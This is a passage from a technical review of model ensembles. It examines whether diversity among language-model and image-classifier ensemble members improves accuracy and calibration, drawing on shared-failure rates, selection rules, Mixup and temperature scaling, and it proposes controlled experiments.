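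Diversity therefore predicts gains at equal accuracy, and this study is the best evidence for it in language models because the measure was computed without the test questions. The effect is small. The diverse ensembles had 1.95 more correct answers per 100 before the regression and 0.84 more after it. The 200 ensembles come from only 38 models, so they must overlap heavily, and Tieman and Markou did not repeat the test on new models.

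Diversity also did not make these ensembles better than their best members. Under plurality voting, with ties left unanswered, the diverse ensembles answered 78.1% of questions correctly and the matched ones 76.8%. The best member, which Tieman and Markou chose using the other half of the questions, answered 84.7% correctly.

### Questions that every model misses

An ensemble that always returns one of its members' answers must be wrong whenever all the members are wrong. Majority voting, weighted voting and routing, which sends each question to one model, all work this way. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calls the share of questions that all the members get wrong β. The accuracy of these methods is therefore at most 1 − β. The best member misses those questions too, so the most these methods can gain over it is its error rate minus β.

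Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems with open answers. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). The best model had an error rate of 16.4%, so choosing perfectly among the 67 answers to each problem would raise accuracy by only 11.2 points.

Pairwise correlations gave a much lower estimate of β. Chen fitted the same kind of model of latent error scores as Turkmen and colleagues, with a separate correlation for each pair, and it predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.3% of problems. A single average correlation gave 2.1%. In random subsets of the models, the ratio of the actual joint failure rate to the predicted rate was 1 for two models, by construction, and grew with subset size to 2.5 for all 67.

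Chen attributes this to questions that every model gets wrong. If these make up 5% of questions, and each model errs independently on 15% of the rest, then two models are both wrong on 7.1% of all questions, ten models are all wrong on 5.0%, and a thousand models are still all wrong on 5%. The latent-score model, fitted to the same pairs, predicts that this rate keeps falling towards zero as more models are added.

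The estimate is based on 17 problems and has a 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1%. Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on yes-or-no medical questions and found that the latent-score model reproduced the number of simultaneous errors well. The two findings are compatible if the discrepancy matters mainly for large pools and open answers, and most ensembles have only a few members.

### Why this limits every pairwise measure

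Chen also proves that, for three or more members, pairwise statistics can't determine β. For example, Pairs and One-or-All have the same double fault, but β is zero in Pairs and 10% in One-or-All.

Like disagreement, double fault and error correlation, pairwise mutual information between predicted labels is calculated from two members at a time, so it misses any dependence that appears only among three or more. More data or a better estimator would not fix this. A weak link between pairwise mutual information and accuracy gain, with member accuracy held fixed, could mean that diversity matters little, or that the relevant diversity lies in groups of three or more.

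For three members, β is the F in Kim's identity, where it has a plus sign. With the pairwise tables fixed, the vote is therefore more accurate when there are more questions that everyone misses. This is why One-or-All has the lower ceiling but the more accurate vote. For a given number of errors, a vote does best when the errors are concentrated on a few questions, which it gets wrong anyway, and every other question has at most one error. The ceiling limits what a perfect chooser could gain, but it doesn't predict how accurate a vote will be.

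A low β can be misleading on multiple-choice tests. In Chen's multiple-choice run of GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the 52 models with complete answers got each question right. When Chen asked 79 of the same questions without the options, every model missed the same 10, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. With 52 models and four options, at least one model will usually pick the right letter, if only by luck, and a combiner can't identify which lucky guess is correct.

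Chen also ran a test that came close to measuring the effect of diversity at fixed member accuracy. It compared combining three answers from the best single model with combining answers from three different models, drawn from a group of six with accuracies between 74% and 86.5%. Errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models. The mixed ensemble was 2.7 points more accurate on average and led in all 60 random partitions of the answers. This favors diversity, since most of the mixed members were weaker than the best single model. On MATH-500, where different models had an error correlation of 0.59, the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

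The result reversed when members were not matched for accuracy. Chen tested all 455 sets of three from a pool of 15 models and found that the vote scored, on average, 10 points below the best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below it on a mixture of easier tests.

### Choosing members for what they add

A researcher can choose ensembles by different rules and compare their accuracy, instead of correlating diversity with gain. Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors are independent, the best ensemble of a given size consists of the most accurate models. So if another rule does better on real models, the reason must be the way their errors depend on one another.

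The paper's selection rule adds, at each step, the model that contributes the most new information about the true label. On the medical questions, it had an error rate of 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate models, even though it chose weaker members. In one run, its five models averaged 78.4% accuracy, against about 80% for the top five. On MMLU, its error rate was 14.4% with four models and 14.1% with six, against 15.0% and 14.9% for the most accurate four and six.

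In the runs that Turkmen and colleagues list in detail, the best single model was GPT-5-chat on the medical questions, with an error rate of 16.9%, and GPT-4.1 on MMLU, with 15.0%. Ensembles of the most accurate models did no better than these, while choosing the models by information lowered the error rate by 0.6 to 0.9 points but required four to six times as many model calls as using one model.

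On MMLU, the version that only penalizes overlapping answers chose Llama-3.3-70B (77.2%) second and GPT-4.1-nano (69.2%) third. The full rule chose Qwen3-235B (82.2%) and Kimi K2 (82.1%) instead. Both rules reward difference, but the full rule, which also counts what errors share, selected stronger models that also differed. Similarly, *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that teams chosen by both their members' quality and two measures of how much their errors and predictions differ consistently beat teams of the same size chosen from the same pools on quality alone.

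Selecting for diversity works badly when the models in the pool differ widely in accuracy. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight rules for choosing from 23 models with between 2 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, on three sets of hard science questions. The rules selected for accuracy, diversity of correct answers, diversity of errors, and combinations of these, among other criteria. Adding models nearly always lowered the accuracy of the vote relative to the best member, and most rules produced ensembles that did worse than that member alone. Under majority voting on two of the three question sets, accuracy fell most steeply for ensembles chosen for diversity alone. Accurate models tended to get the same questions right, so a rule that favors models with different correct answers will tend to pick weak ones.

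The only groups that occasionally beat their best member in a vote came from a single model family, such as Gemma 4. This is weak evidence against diversity, because these groups had low accuracy overall and each competed only with its own best member. Marjanović and colleagues' vote also gave a model with 2 billion parameters the same weight as the strongest one, whereas Turkmen and colleagues learned from labelled data how to interpret each pattern of answers. The pools also differed, with most of the models in Turkmen and colleagues' ensembles within ten points of one another.

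### What counts as a gain from diversity

Many ensembles of language models have no vote at all. Another model, the aggregator, reads the members' answers and writes a final one. In October 2026, Kim (2026), in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?*, tested how much of the gain in such systems comes from having different answers. The aggregator received the question in one of four forms:

- with no candidate answers
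- with one candidate answer, and the other slots empty
- with one candidate answer repeated in every slot
- with answers from different models

The third form is an ensemble of identical members. Kim repeated each model's answer in turn and averaged the results, so this ensemble has no diversity but the same average member accuracy as the mixed one. The difference between the two ensembles looks like the effect of diversity at fixed accuracy. On MultiHopRAG, whose questions draw on several documents, that difference was 9.3 points for two models.

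But the mixed answers were only 1.0 point better than a single answer shown once, and 3.0 points worse than showing no candidate answers. Most of the 9.3 points came from repetition making the comparison ensemble worse.

Kim then ran three models on 200 questions from FRAMES, another test that requires combining facts, and replaced the original three with stronger ones. The table gives the aggregator's accuracy.

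| Candidate answers | Original models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One, shown once | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| One, repeated three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| Three, from different models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

With the original models, diversity raised accuracy by 2.7 points compared with repetition but lowered it by 3.7 points compared with a single answer. With the stronger models, it raised accuracy by 3.3 points over repetition and 6.7 points over a single answer. Replacing the members raised accuracy by 20.5 points, of which the increased benefit of diversity accounts for 0.7 points when measured against repetition, or 10.3 when measured against a single answer.

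An exploratory breakdown suggests why repetition is an unsteady baseline. With the original models, repeating a wrong answer lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, and repeating a right one raised it by 2.4. Repetition probably makes the aggregator more likely to copy an answer, so it hurts when the candidates are mostly wrong and helps when they are mostly right.

The stronger models also had more reasoning effort and a far higher output limit, so model choice alone doesn't explain the 20.5 points. One aggregator produced most of the results, and the automatic judge that marked the answers agreed with people on 50 of 60 checked responses. In a separate run with a different setup, the strongest of the three new models scored 61.5% on FRAMES without an aggregator, almost the same as the 62.0% all three reached together.

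### An experiment that would settle it

These studies either observe models that differ in many ways or match ensembles on their average accuracy. The cleanest alternative is to vary diversity deliberately. Eisenstein and colleagues did this for reward models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did it for small language models, but they measured log loss and had only one pair of each kind.

For a decisive test, researchers would train a few dozen models of one design on the same budget, in groups that share none, a third, two thirds or nearly all of their training. They would use one set of questions to pick members of nearly equal accuracy. On a second set, they would measure pairwise mutual information, double fault and the share of questions that all members miss. They would score the ensembles on a third set, using free-form answers so that lucky guesses don't look like diversity, and combine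 the members both by majority vote and with a combiner trained on labelled data.

The third set would have to be large. Suppose that on 10% of questions, one ensemble's vote is right and the other's is wrong. The test would then need about 7,800 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of one percentage point at the 5% significance level. Kim's benchmarks had 400 to 578. Each group would also need several ensembles, because otherwise one lucky training run could be mistaken for an effect of sharing.

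If accuracy gains rose steadily as the models shared less training, low diversity would be a cause of the missing gains, and the slope would measure the size of its effect. A flat line would support the view that similarity among equally strong members is harmless. Repeating the experiment at two or three model sizes would show whether the slope flattens as members get stronger. Comparing each ensemble with a single larger model trained on the same total budget would show whether ensembling is the better use of that budget.

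## Are more diverse ensembles better calibrated?

If ensembles fail because their members are too alike, an ensemble of near-identical members should be as overconfident as a single model, and making the members differ should fix that. If low diversity is mostly a by-product of strong members, extra diversity should improve calibration little more than a better model would. In support of the first view, Zamyatin and colleagues found that a BatchEnsemble with nearly identical members was hardly better calibrated than a single network, while a deep ensemble was much better calibrated. In support of the second, Abe and colleagues matched an ensemble with one larger network on the Brier score, which depends on calibration as well as accuracy.

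### How averaging lowers confidence

A classifier's confidence in an answer is the probability it gives to its top label. When an ensemble averages probabilities, its confidence can't exceed the members' average confidence:

max p̄(y | x) ≤ (1/M) Σ max pₘ(y | x)

where each maximum is over the labels y. The proof takes one step. The ensemble's probability for its top label is the mean of the members' probabilities for that label, and each of these is at most that member's highest probability. The two sides are equal if every member has the same top label. Otherwise the ensemble is less confident than its average member.

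Averaging lowers confidence below the members' mean confidence only when the members disagree about the top label. Two members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.65 average to 0.80, which is also their mean confidence. Two members that give "yes" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 average to 0.5, which is 0.1 below their mean confidence of 0.6. The first pair has the higher per-input mutual information, 0.11 bits against 0.03, so that measure is a poor guide to how much averaging lowers confidence.

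Call confidence minus accuracy, averaged over all inputs, the excess confidence. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Then

ensemble's excess = members' average excess − fall in confidence − gain in accuracy

The table applies this to three members that answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and is equally confident in every answer. All three agree on 52% of questions, and the ensemble is then as confident as they are. They split two to one on the other 48%, which lowers the ensemble's confidence. For example, if each member is 99% confident, the ensemble is 66.3% confident. The ensemble is 89.6% accurate overall.

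| Each member's confidence | Members' excess | Ensemble's average confidence | Ensemble's excess | Members' ECE | Ensemble's ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | +19 points | 83.3% | −6.3 points | 0.190 | 0.068 |
| 90% | +10 points | 77.2% | −12.4 points | 0.100 | 0.124 |
| 80% | 0 | 70.4% | −19.2 points | 0 | 0.192 |

Averaging removes most of the miscalibration when the members are very overconfident, but it makes the ensemble miscalibrated when the members are perfectly calibrated. The last row is an example of a general rule. If the members' mean confidence equals their mean accuracy, the ensemble's mean confidence can't be higher than that accuracy, so an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident.

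Lower confidence also doesn't help if the members disagree on the wrong questions. In both the Pairs and One-or-All ensembles, the members split two to one on 30% of questions. If every member is 90% confident, both ensembles have an average confidence of 82%. Pairs is 70% accurate, so it is overconfident by 12 points, while One-or-All is 90% accurate, so it is underconfident by 8.

Real neural networks are often overconfident, which is why averaging usually helps them. Fredsgaard and Schmidt trained ensembles both with and without a tuned penalty on large weights. Omitting the penalty generally makes networks more overconfident. The table gives the ECE of the average member and of the ensemble.

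| Task | Member, tuned penalty | Ensemble, tuned penalty | Member, no penalty | Ensemble, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.018 |
| Graphs | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.143 | 0.105 |
| Tabular data | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| News articles | 0.045 | 0.020 | 0.103 | 0.029 |

Ensembling lowered ECE in all eight cases, and by more when the members were worse calibrated. On the images, it lowered ECE by 0.040 without the penalty and by 0.003 with it. But the ensembles of better-calibrated members had the lower ECE on every task, so poorly calibrated members aren't something to aim for.

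### Different training for each member

In *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, Stickland and Murray (2020) tried to improve ensemble calibration by training each member differently. They trained four-member BatchEnsembles on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and tested them on clean images and on images with 15 types of corruption not used in training, such as noise and blur.

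They varied the strength of three training methods:

- AugMix blends a picture with randomly altered copies of itself. The four members trained at strengths 1, 2, 3 and 4, or all at strength 3.
- Adversarial perturbation changes pixels slightly in the direction that raises the training loss. Each member had its own strength, from 0 to 0.15, or the four strengths were reshuffled among members at every step.
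- Stochastic depth skips some of a network's connections at random. Each member had its own skipping probability, from 0 to 0.15, or all had 0.075.

The table gives ECE in percentage points (1 point is 0.01), first with the same strengths for all members and then with different ones.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.48 → 1.41 | 4.76 → 4.69 | 4.39 → 4.30 | 10.7 → 10.2 |
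| Adversarial perturbation | 1.34 → 1.29 | 4.49 → 4.75 | 14.3 → 13.2 | 19.9 → 18.9 |
| Stochastic depth | 1.70 → 1.45 | 9.91 → 8.50 | 15.6 → 14.2 | 28.7 → 24.7 |

Different strengths gave a lower ECE in all six comparisons on corrupted images and in five of six on clean ones. One sentence in the paper's text states the opposite, but its tables are clear. Error rates changed by at most 0.4 points, with no consistent direction, so calibration under corruption improved without a matching gain in accuracy.

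Several of the gains on clean pictures are too small to trust. Even a perfectly calibrated ensemble gets an ECE above zero on a finite test. If nine in ten of its answers on 5,000 pictures are about 98% confident and the rest fall evenly into ten lower bins, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.65 points. A difference of 0.05 is therefore hard to interpret. Stickland and Murray also calculated a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Using different strengths improved this variant in only three of the six clean comparisons, but again in all six corrupted ones.

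It is less clear that diversity caused the improvement. Stickland and Murray never measured how much the members' predictions differed, so their evidence doesn't fully support their title. In the AugMix comparison, the members given different strengths also trained on slightly milder alterations, with an average strength of 2.5 instead of 3.

The choice of training method affected calibration far more than varying its strength did. A BatchEnsemble trained with none of the three methods had an ECE of 13.2 points on corrupted CIFAR-10. AugMix at equal strength cut this to 4.39, and different strengths took off another 0.09, so these tables are better evidence about AugMix than about diversity. With stochastic depth, different strengths beat equal ones, but both were worse on corrupted images than using no stochastic depth.

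### When the ensemble becomes underconfident

In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found a case where averaging harms calibration. They used Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two pictures and blends the labels to match, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has the label "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". Mixup makes a network less confident, and earlier work had found that it improves the calibration of single networks.

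Wen and colleagues added Mixup to ensembles of Wide ResNets, a type of image classifier. Mixup raised accuracy throughout, but its effect on expected calibration error (ECE) depended on the images.

| Ensemble of four | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.129 | 0.191 |
| BatchEnsemble with Mixup | 0.064 | 0.097 | 0.093 | 0.088 |
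| Deep ensemble | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.138 |
| Deep ensemble with Mixup | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.089 |

On clean images, Mixup made the calibration of both kinds of ensemble several times worse. Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with confidence at each confidence level on CIFAR-100 and found that only the models trained with Mixup were underconfident, and that the ensemble was more underconfident than the single network. Mixup had already lowered the members' confidence, and averaging lowered it again. The extra reduction helped on corrupted images, where networks tend to be overconfident.

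Like Mixup, label smoothing worsened the ensembles' ECE, especially when it moved 20% or more of each training label's probability to the other classes. On ImageNet, however, Mixup raised a BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 0.020 to 0.021.

As a remedy, Wen and colleagues applied Mixup only to classes on which the model was overconfident, checking each class on held-out images after every pass through the training data. The model was rarely overconfident on easy classes such as cars and ships, but it was overconfident on cats and dogs in more than 80% of passes. The change cut the BatchEnsemble's ECE on CIFAR-10 from 0.064 to 0.012 and kept nearly all the accuracy gain. It worked less well for deep ensembles, whose ECE fell from 0.062 to 0.019, more than twice the 0.008 they had without Mixup. This would fit the mechanism if the separately trained members disagree more, but Wen and colleagues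 didn't test that.

Softened labels can't be the whole explanation for poor calibration in ensembles. AugMix doesn't soften labels, yet it raised the ECE of deep ensembles on CIFAR-100 from 0.021 to 0.051. On CIFAR-10, it gave them the lowest ECE, 0.006.

Wen and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Stickland and Murray. Both found improvements on corrupted images, where networks are usually overconfident. On clean images, whether lower confidence helps depends on how confident the members were to begin with, which diversity doesn't measure.

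### Correcting the ensemble after training

Miscalibration that comes from averaging is often easy to fix with temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a number T, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25, while a T below 1 raises confidence.

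Suppose we average the predictions of the three calibrated members in the last row of the first table and then apply T = 1/3. Confidence on unanimous questions rises from 80% to 98.5%, which is exactly the ensemble's accuracy on them. On split questions, where the ensemble's accuracy is 80%, confidence rises from 60% to 77.1%. The ECE falls from 0.192 to 0.014, and the ensemble's answers stay the same.

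Rahaman and Thiéry (2021) proposed this order, averaging first and scaling afterwards, in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*. According to Wen and colleagues, Rahaman and Thiéry also found that ensembles trained with Mixup can be underconfident. Fredsgaard and Schmidt summarize *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) as finding that calibrating the members one by one doesn't guarantee a calibrated ensemble and can make it underconfident.

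Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this in November 2025. They either gave each member its own temperature or chose one temperature for all members that minimized the log loss of their averaged prediction. The table gives the ensemble's ECE with 5% of the training data set aside to fit the temperatures.

| Task | No scaling | One temperature per member | One joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images (CIFAR-10) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
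| Graphs | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Tabular data | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News articles | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Scaling members separately made the ensemble's calibration worse on three of four tasks. This happened on the images even though scaling improved the members' calibration, as the mechanism predicts. Joint scaling was never worse than separate scaling, but it improved calibration on only two tasks and worsened it on the graphs. Only about 160 graphs were set aside, probably too few to estimate a temperature well. In a separate comparison with one random seed, scaling after averaging gave nearly the same log loss and ECE as joint scaling before averaging.

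The same pattern appeared when training stopped at the point that was best for the whole ensemble. Individual members generally became worse calibrated, but the ensemble's ECE improved on three tasks and stayed the same on the graphs. Temperature scaling afterwards brought no significant further benefit.

A temperature only works on data like that used to fit it. Wen and colleagues combined temperature scaling with their selective form of Mixup, and ECE improved on clean images but not on corrupted ones. Extra diversity may therefore add little on familiar inputs, where a temperature fitted to a modest labelled set can correct an ensemble's general over- or underconfidence. It could still help on unfamiliar inputs, where there are no labels to refit the temperature.

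### Making members more or less alike

Fredsgaard and Schmidt also varied how similar the members of a BatchEnsemble were by changing the starting values of the factors by which each member multiplies the shared weights. They drew the numbers that determine these factors from a distribution centered on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5, or set each number to +1 or −1 at random. The table gives the results for four members on CIFAR-10.

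| Ensemble | Per-input mutual information | ECE | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.058 | 11.0% |
| BatchEnsemble, standard deviation 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 10.2% |
| BatchEnsemble, random signs | 0.106 | 0.020 | 7.9% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.086 | 0.014 | 6.7% |

Among the BatchEnsembles, calibration improved steadily as diversity rose. This is the most direct support for the view that similar members explain poor calibration. However, the error rate also fell, and the ensemble with random signs trained about three times as long as the others before its stopping rule took effect. The deep ensemble was better calibrated than the BatchEnsemble with random signs, even though it was less diverse.

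Stickland and Murray used a standard deviation of 0.5 for their starting values. If their members were as similar as the second row suggests, their ensemble had more to gain than most from training members differently, and a deep ensemble might gain less.

*LoMETab* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of BatchEnsemble for tabular data. Each member still modifies shared weights, but its modification can have a higher rank, which allows more complicated patterns, and its starting scale can be adjusted. Varying the rank and scale together changed the divergence between members' predictions by up to several orders of magnitude.

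More diversity improved accuracy only up to a point. On a physics dataset, at the highest rank, increasing the starting scale from 0.1 to 1 raised the disagreement rate from 1% to 15% and accuracy from 72.0% to 73.0%. Increasing the scale to 3 raised disagreement to 16% but lowered accuracy to 72.6%.

Choi and colleagues compared their 16-member ensembles with TabM, an existing BatchEnsemble for tabular data, on five classification datasets. On three of these, some settings improved both accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE). On a forest cover dataset, accuracy rose by 2.6% but ECE got worse. They conclude that more diversity alone doesn't solve calibration, and that the form and size of the differences between members matter.

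I put more weight on the forest-cover result than on the three successes. Choi and colleagues reported the best of 25 settings for each dataset, which makes improvements easier to find and a worse ECE harder to dismiss. But the worse ECE doesn't show whether the ensemble became overconfident or underconfident, because ECE counts gaps in both directions as positive.

### Disagreement as a warning of error

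Even if diversity doesn't make an ensemble's probabilities more trustworthy, disagreement between its members could show which answers to distrust. Jiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the rate at which two separately trained networks disagree on new data roughly equals their error rate, so one could estimate the error rate without labels.

They explained this by calibration. Suppose 80% of members answer A and 20% answer B on some group of inputs, and the ensemble is calibrated, so A is right on 80% of these inputs and B on the rest. A random member is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two random members agree with probability 0.68 by the same sum, so the error rate and the disagreement rate are both 32%.

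If A is right on only 60% of the inputs, a random member's error rate rises to 44%, but the disagreement rate is still 32%. Disagreement therefore understates the error of an overconfident ensemble. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular because we have to know that the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires the labels we hoped to do without.

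They then tested whether calibration can be assumed. They trained 25 Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Starting with the pictures on which the ensemble disagreed least, they gradually included those with more disagreement. ECE and two other calibration errors rose on both datasets and were higher overall on CINIC-10. The same happened on ImageNet and PACS, another image dataset.

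The worked example above behaves in the same way, with the ensemble's probabilities least reliable where its members disagree. When the three members are 99% confident, the ensemble's confidence is within 0.5 percentage points of its accuracy on unanimous questions but 13.7 points too low on split ones.

Disagreement still predicted errors well in Kirsch and Gal's experiment, where the error rate rose almost in a straight line as they included pictures with more disagreement. So we can use disagreement to rank answers by risk, but not as a direct estimate of how often they will be wrong.

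For ordinary deep ensembles, their measure of disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn from the averaged prediction differ. It can be equally high when members disagree confidently and when they are all unsure. Per-input mutual information distinguishes these cases, and many researchers expected it to be especially good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, reasoning that training doesn't constrain how members behave on such inputs.

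Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested that expectation with five ResNet-50 networks and 200 classes from ImageNet. They added unfamiliar pictures from nine other sources, including similar objects, medical photographs and random noise, and measured how well different scores distinguished these from pictures of the 200 classes. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar picture scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 50% for guessing.

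| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Per-input mutual information | 83.5% |
| Entropy of a single network's prediction | 86.0% |
| Average entropy of the members' predictions | 88.1% |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.2% |
| Energy, averaged over members | 90.2% |

Per-input mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network. Adding mutual information to the members' average entropy, which gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, raised the AUROC by only about 0.1 points.

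Mutual information is large only when members make confident predictions that differ. With 200 classes, a prediction's entropy can be at most 7.6 bits, so if the members' predictions have an average entropy of 7 bits, the mutual information can be at most 0.6 bits, however much the members differ. Unfamiliar pictures mostly made each network uncertain on its own, which left little room for mutual information to rise.

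The exception was ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained ResNet makes confident mistakes on them. Per-input mutual information gave the best result there, probably because the ensemble members were individually confident, so it may be worth keeping alongside entropy as a check for confident mistakes.

Xia and Bouganis found that an ensemble gains from diversity among its members, although the amount of disagreement on a given picture was a poor signal of unfamiliarity. Each member can serve as a detector of unfamiliar pictures, and the members make different detection errors, so averaging their scores works better than using one. The best score in their table, energy, is calculated from a network's raw scores before they become probabilities. Averaging it over five members raised the AUROC from 88.6% to 90.2%.

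Their experiment used one type of network and pictures that belong to none of the 200 classes, so it is weaker evidence about finding mistakes on ordinary inputs, which is what a doctor or reviewer usually needs when deciding which cases to check.

### Comparing ensembles at equal confidence

None of these experiments varied diversity while holding the members' accuracy and excess confidence fixed. Researchers could do this by extending the experiment proposed above for accuracy gains, in which equally accurate members share different amounts of their training. Setting a separate temperature for each member would give them all the same excess confidence, for example zero in one run and ten points in another.

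Averaging alone should make diversity improve calibration when the members are overconfident, until the ensemble becomes underconfident. When the members are already calibrated, diversity should worsen calibration as soon as the ensemble is more accurate than they are. To test whether diversity has any further effect, researchers could fit one joint temperature to each ensemble on labelled clean data, then compare log loss and excess confidence on new clean and corrupted images. With 10,000 images and 90% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 0.3 points, so a difference of one or two points in excess confidence would be detectable.

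If the more diverse ensembles still had a lower log loss on corrupted pictures at equal accuracy, diversity would be improving their probabilities in a way that adjusting the temperature can't. If the difference disappeared, the calibration benefit of diversity would just be lower confidence, which is much easier to get by changing the temperature.
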